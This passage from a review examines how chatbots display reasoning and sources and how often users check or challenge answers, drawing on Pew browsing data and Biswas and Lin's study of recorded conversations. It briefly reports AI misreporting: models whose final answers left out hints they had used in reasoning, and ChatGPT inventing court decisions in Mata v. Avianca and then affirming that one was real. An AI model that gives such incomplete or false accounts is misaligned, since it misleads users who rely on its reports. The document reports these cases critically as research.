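Kaur and colleagues' participants worked alone, so their results may underestimate what a team would catch. A colleague who knows the subject might well have asked why 38-year-olds seemed unusually rich. However, Hong and colleagues did not count the faults that these meetings caught, and they found most of their interviewees through acquaintances. Meetings can also spread misplaced trust. Some interviewees said that including an explanation reassured other people, whatever it contained. One, who studies how people use such products, worried about colleagues who pile "assumptions on top of assumptions" because everyone around them seems confident.

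*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) asked developers to write explanations for people outside the project and found that the developers were very poor at recognizing their own mistakes. It suggests having a language model criticize the drafts against a list of requirements. This might catch common failings but would not show whether end users understood the explanations.

### What chatbots show their users

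Most lay users now encounter explanations in a chatbot, where the company chooses the form. Besides the justification in the answer, many chatbots show a version of the reasoning that came before it, but often not the original text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning and showed users a model-written summary. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, displayed the reasoning in full.

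A summary is easier to read, but it can leave out information. In the hint tests, many acknowledgements of hints appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answers. A summary might also omit them, and a user who sees only the summary can't tell whether it has.

Chatbots that search the web add links, often as small numbers after a sentence or as a list beside the answer. Google puts links in the AI summaries above its ordinary search results. Readers are more likely to catch a wrong answer by opening these links than by using any other part of the display.

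The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 adults in the United States in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. This difference may partly reflect the kinds of searches that trigger a summary, because someone who asks a simple question may not need to click anything, while someone looking for a particular website does.

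The 1% is far below the 22% to 28% of cases in which people opened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Those people had been asked to find the right answer to a hard question, with the links in front of them. Someone who wants to know when a film came out has much less reason to open a link. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how much links help in everyday use, even if the links work just as well for those who open them.

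### Scrutiny in recorded conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user replies that followed them, from two public collections of chat records. One contains conversations people had shared from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent.

A language model sorted users' replies into checking, challenging and accepting. "What is your source?" counted as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and carrying on without doing either as accepting. In about three quarters of the pairs of answer and reply, the answer contained something a user could check and the reply engaged with it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and accepted the rest. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging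 labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or other authorities, while only 1.3% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin conclude that claims of support far outnumber evidence that users can inspect. The true gap is probably smaller. In a small manual check, only about two thirds of the detected appeals were genuine, which brings 32% down to about 21%. More importantly, the records often lack links that users may have seen. Perplexity is a search engine built around citing sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address, because its records store sources separately. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no comparable place for sources.

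Biswas and Lin also looked at which answers drew more scrutiny, after adjusting for such things as the topic, the model and the length of the answer. They used the relative risk ratio,

(checking ÷ accepting, with the feature) ÷ (checking ÷ accepting, without it).

When answers expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times the ratio for confident answers. If users check ten confident answers for every 100 they accept, they would check 11 uncertain ones for every 100 they accept. For challenging, the figure was 1.04. Hedging therefore seems to make people only slightly more careful, although in technical conversations it noticeably shifted replies from challenging towards checking.

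For answers with a web address, the ratios were much higher, at 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging. This doesn't show that links make people suspicious, because a chatbot may well include a link for a user who has already been asking for evidence and is likely to keep asking. Reasoning text in the record was also associated with more challenging (1.28). But when Biswas and Lin compared the two kinds of scrutiny directly, reasoning text was associated more with challenging in one collection and more with checking in the other, so designers can't count on it to have a consistent effect.

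The features of an answer only weakly predicted the user's reply, scoring 0.551 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.592.

Users questioned 28.7% of answers on average, but scrutiny was too uneven for this figure to describe a typical user. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because code that fails to run reveals a mistake immediately.

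### What the records leave out

Biswas and Lin's records include only answers that received a reply, so they miss anyone who doubts an answer, closes the chat and checks elsewhere. Someone who looks up a claim and then returns with a new question counts as having accepted it. Pew's browsing data have a similar gap, since a person who ignores the links may ask a colleague, open a book or already know the answer.

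Visible checking can also be worthless. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York penalized lawyers in 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had replied that it was. Biswas and Lin's method would label that question as checking, although the lawyer had only asked the same system that invented the decision.

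Neither set of records shows whether the answers were right, which is the largest gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded answers are wrong and users question 287 of the 1,000. The scrutiny rate would be 28.7% whether those 287 included all of the wrong answers or none of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to grade the answers and find out what each person finally did with them.
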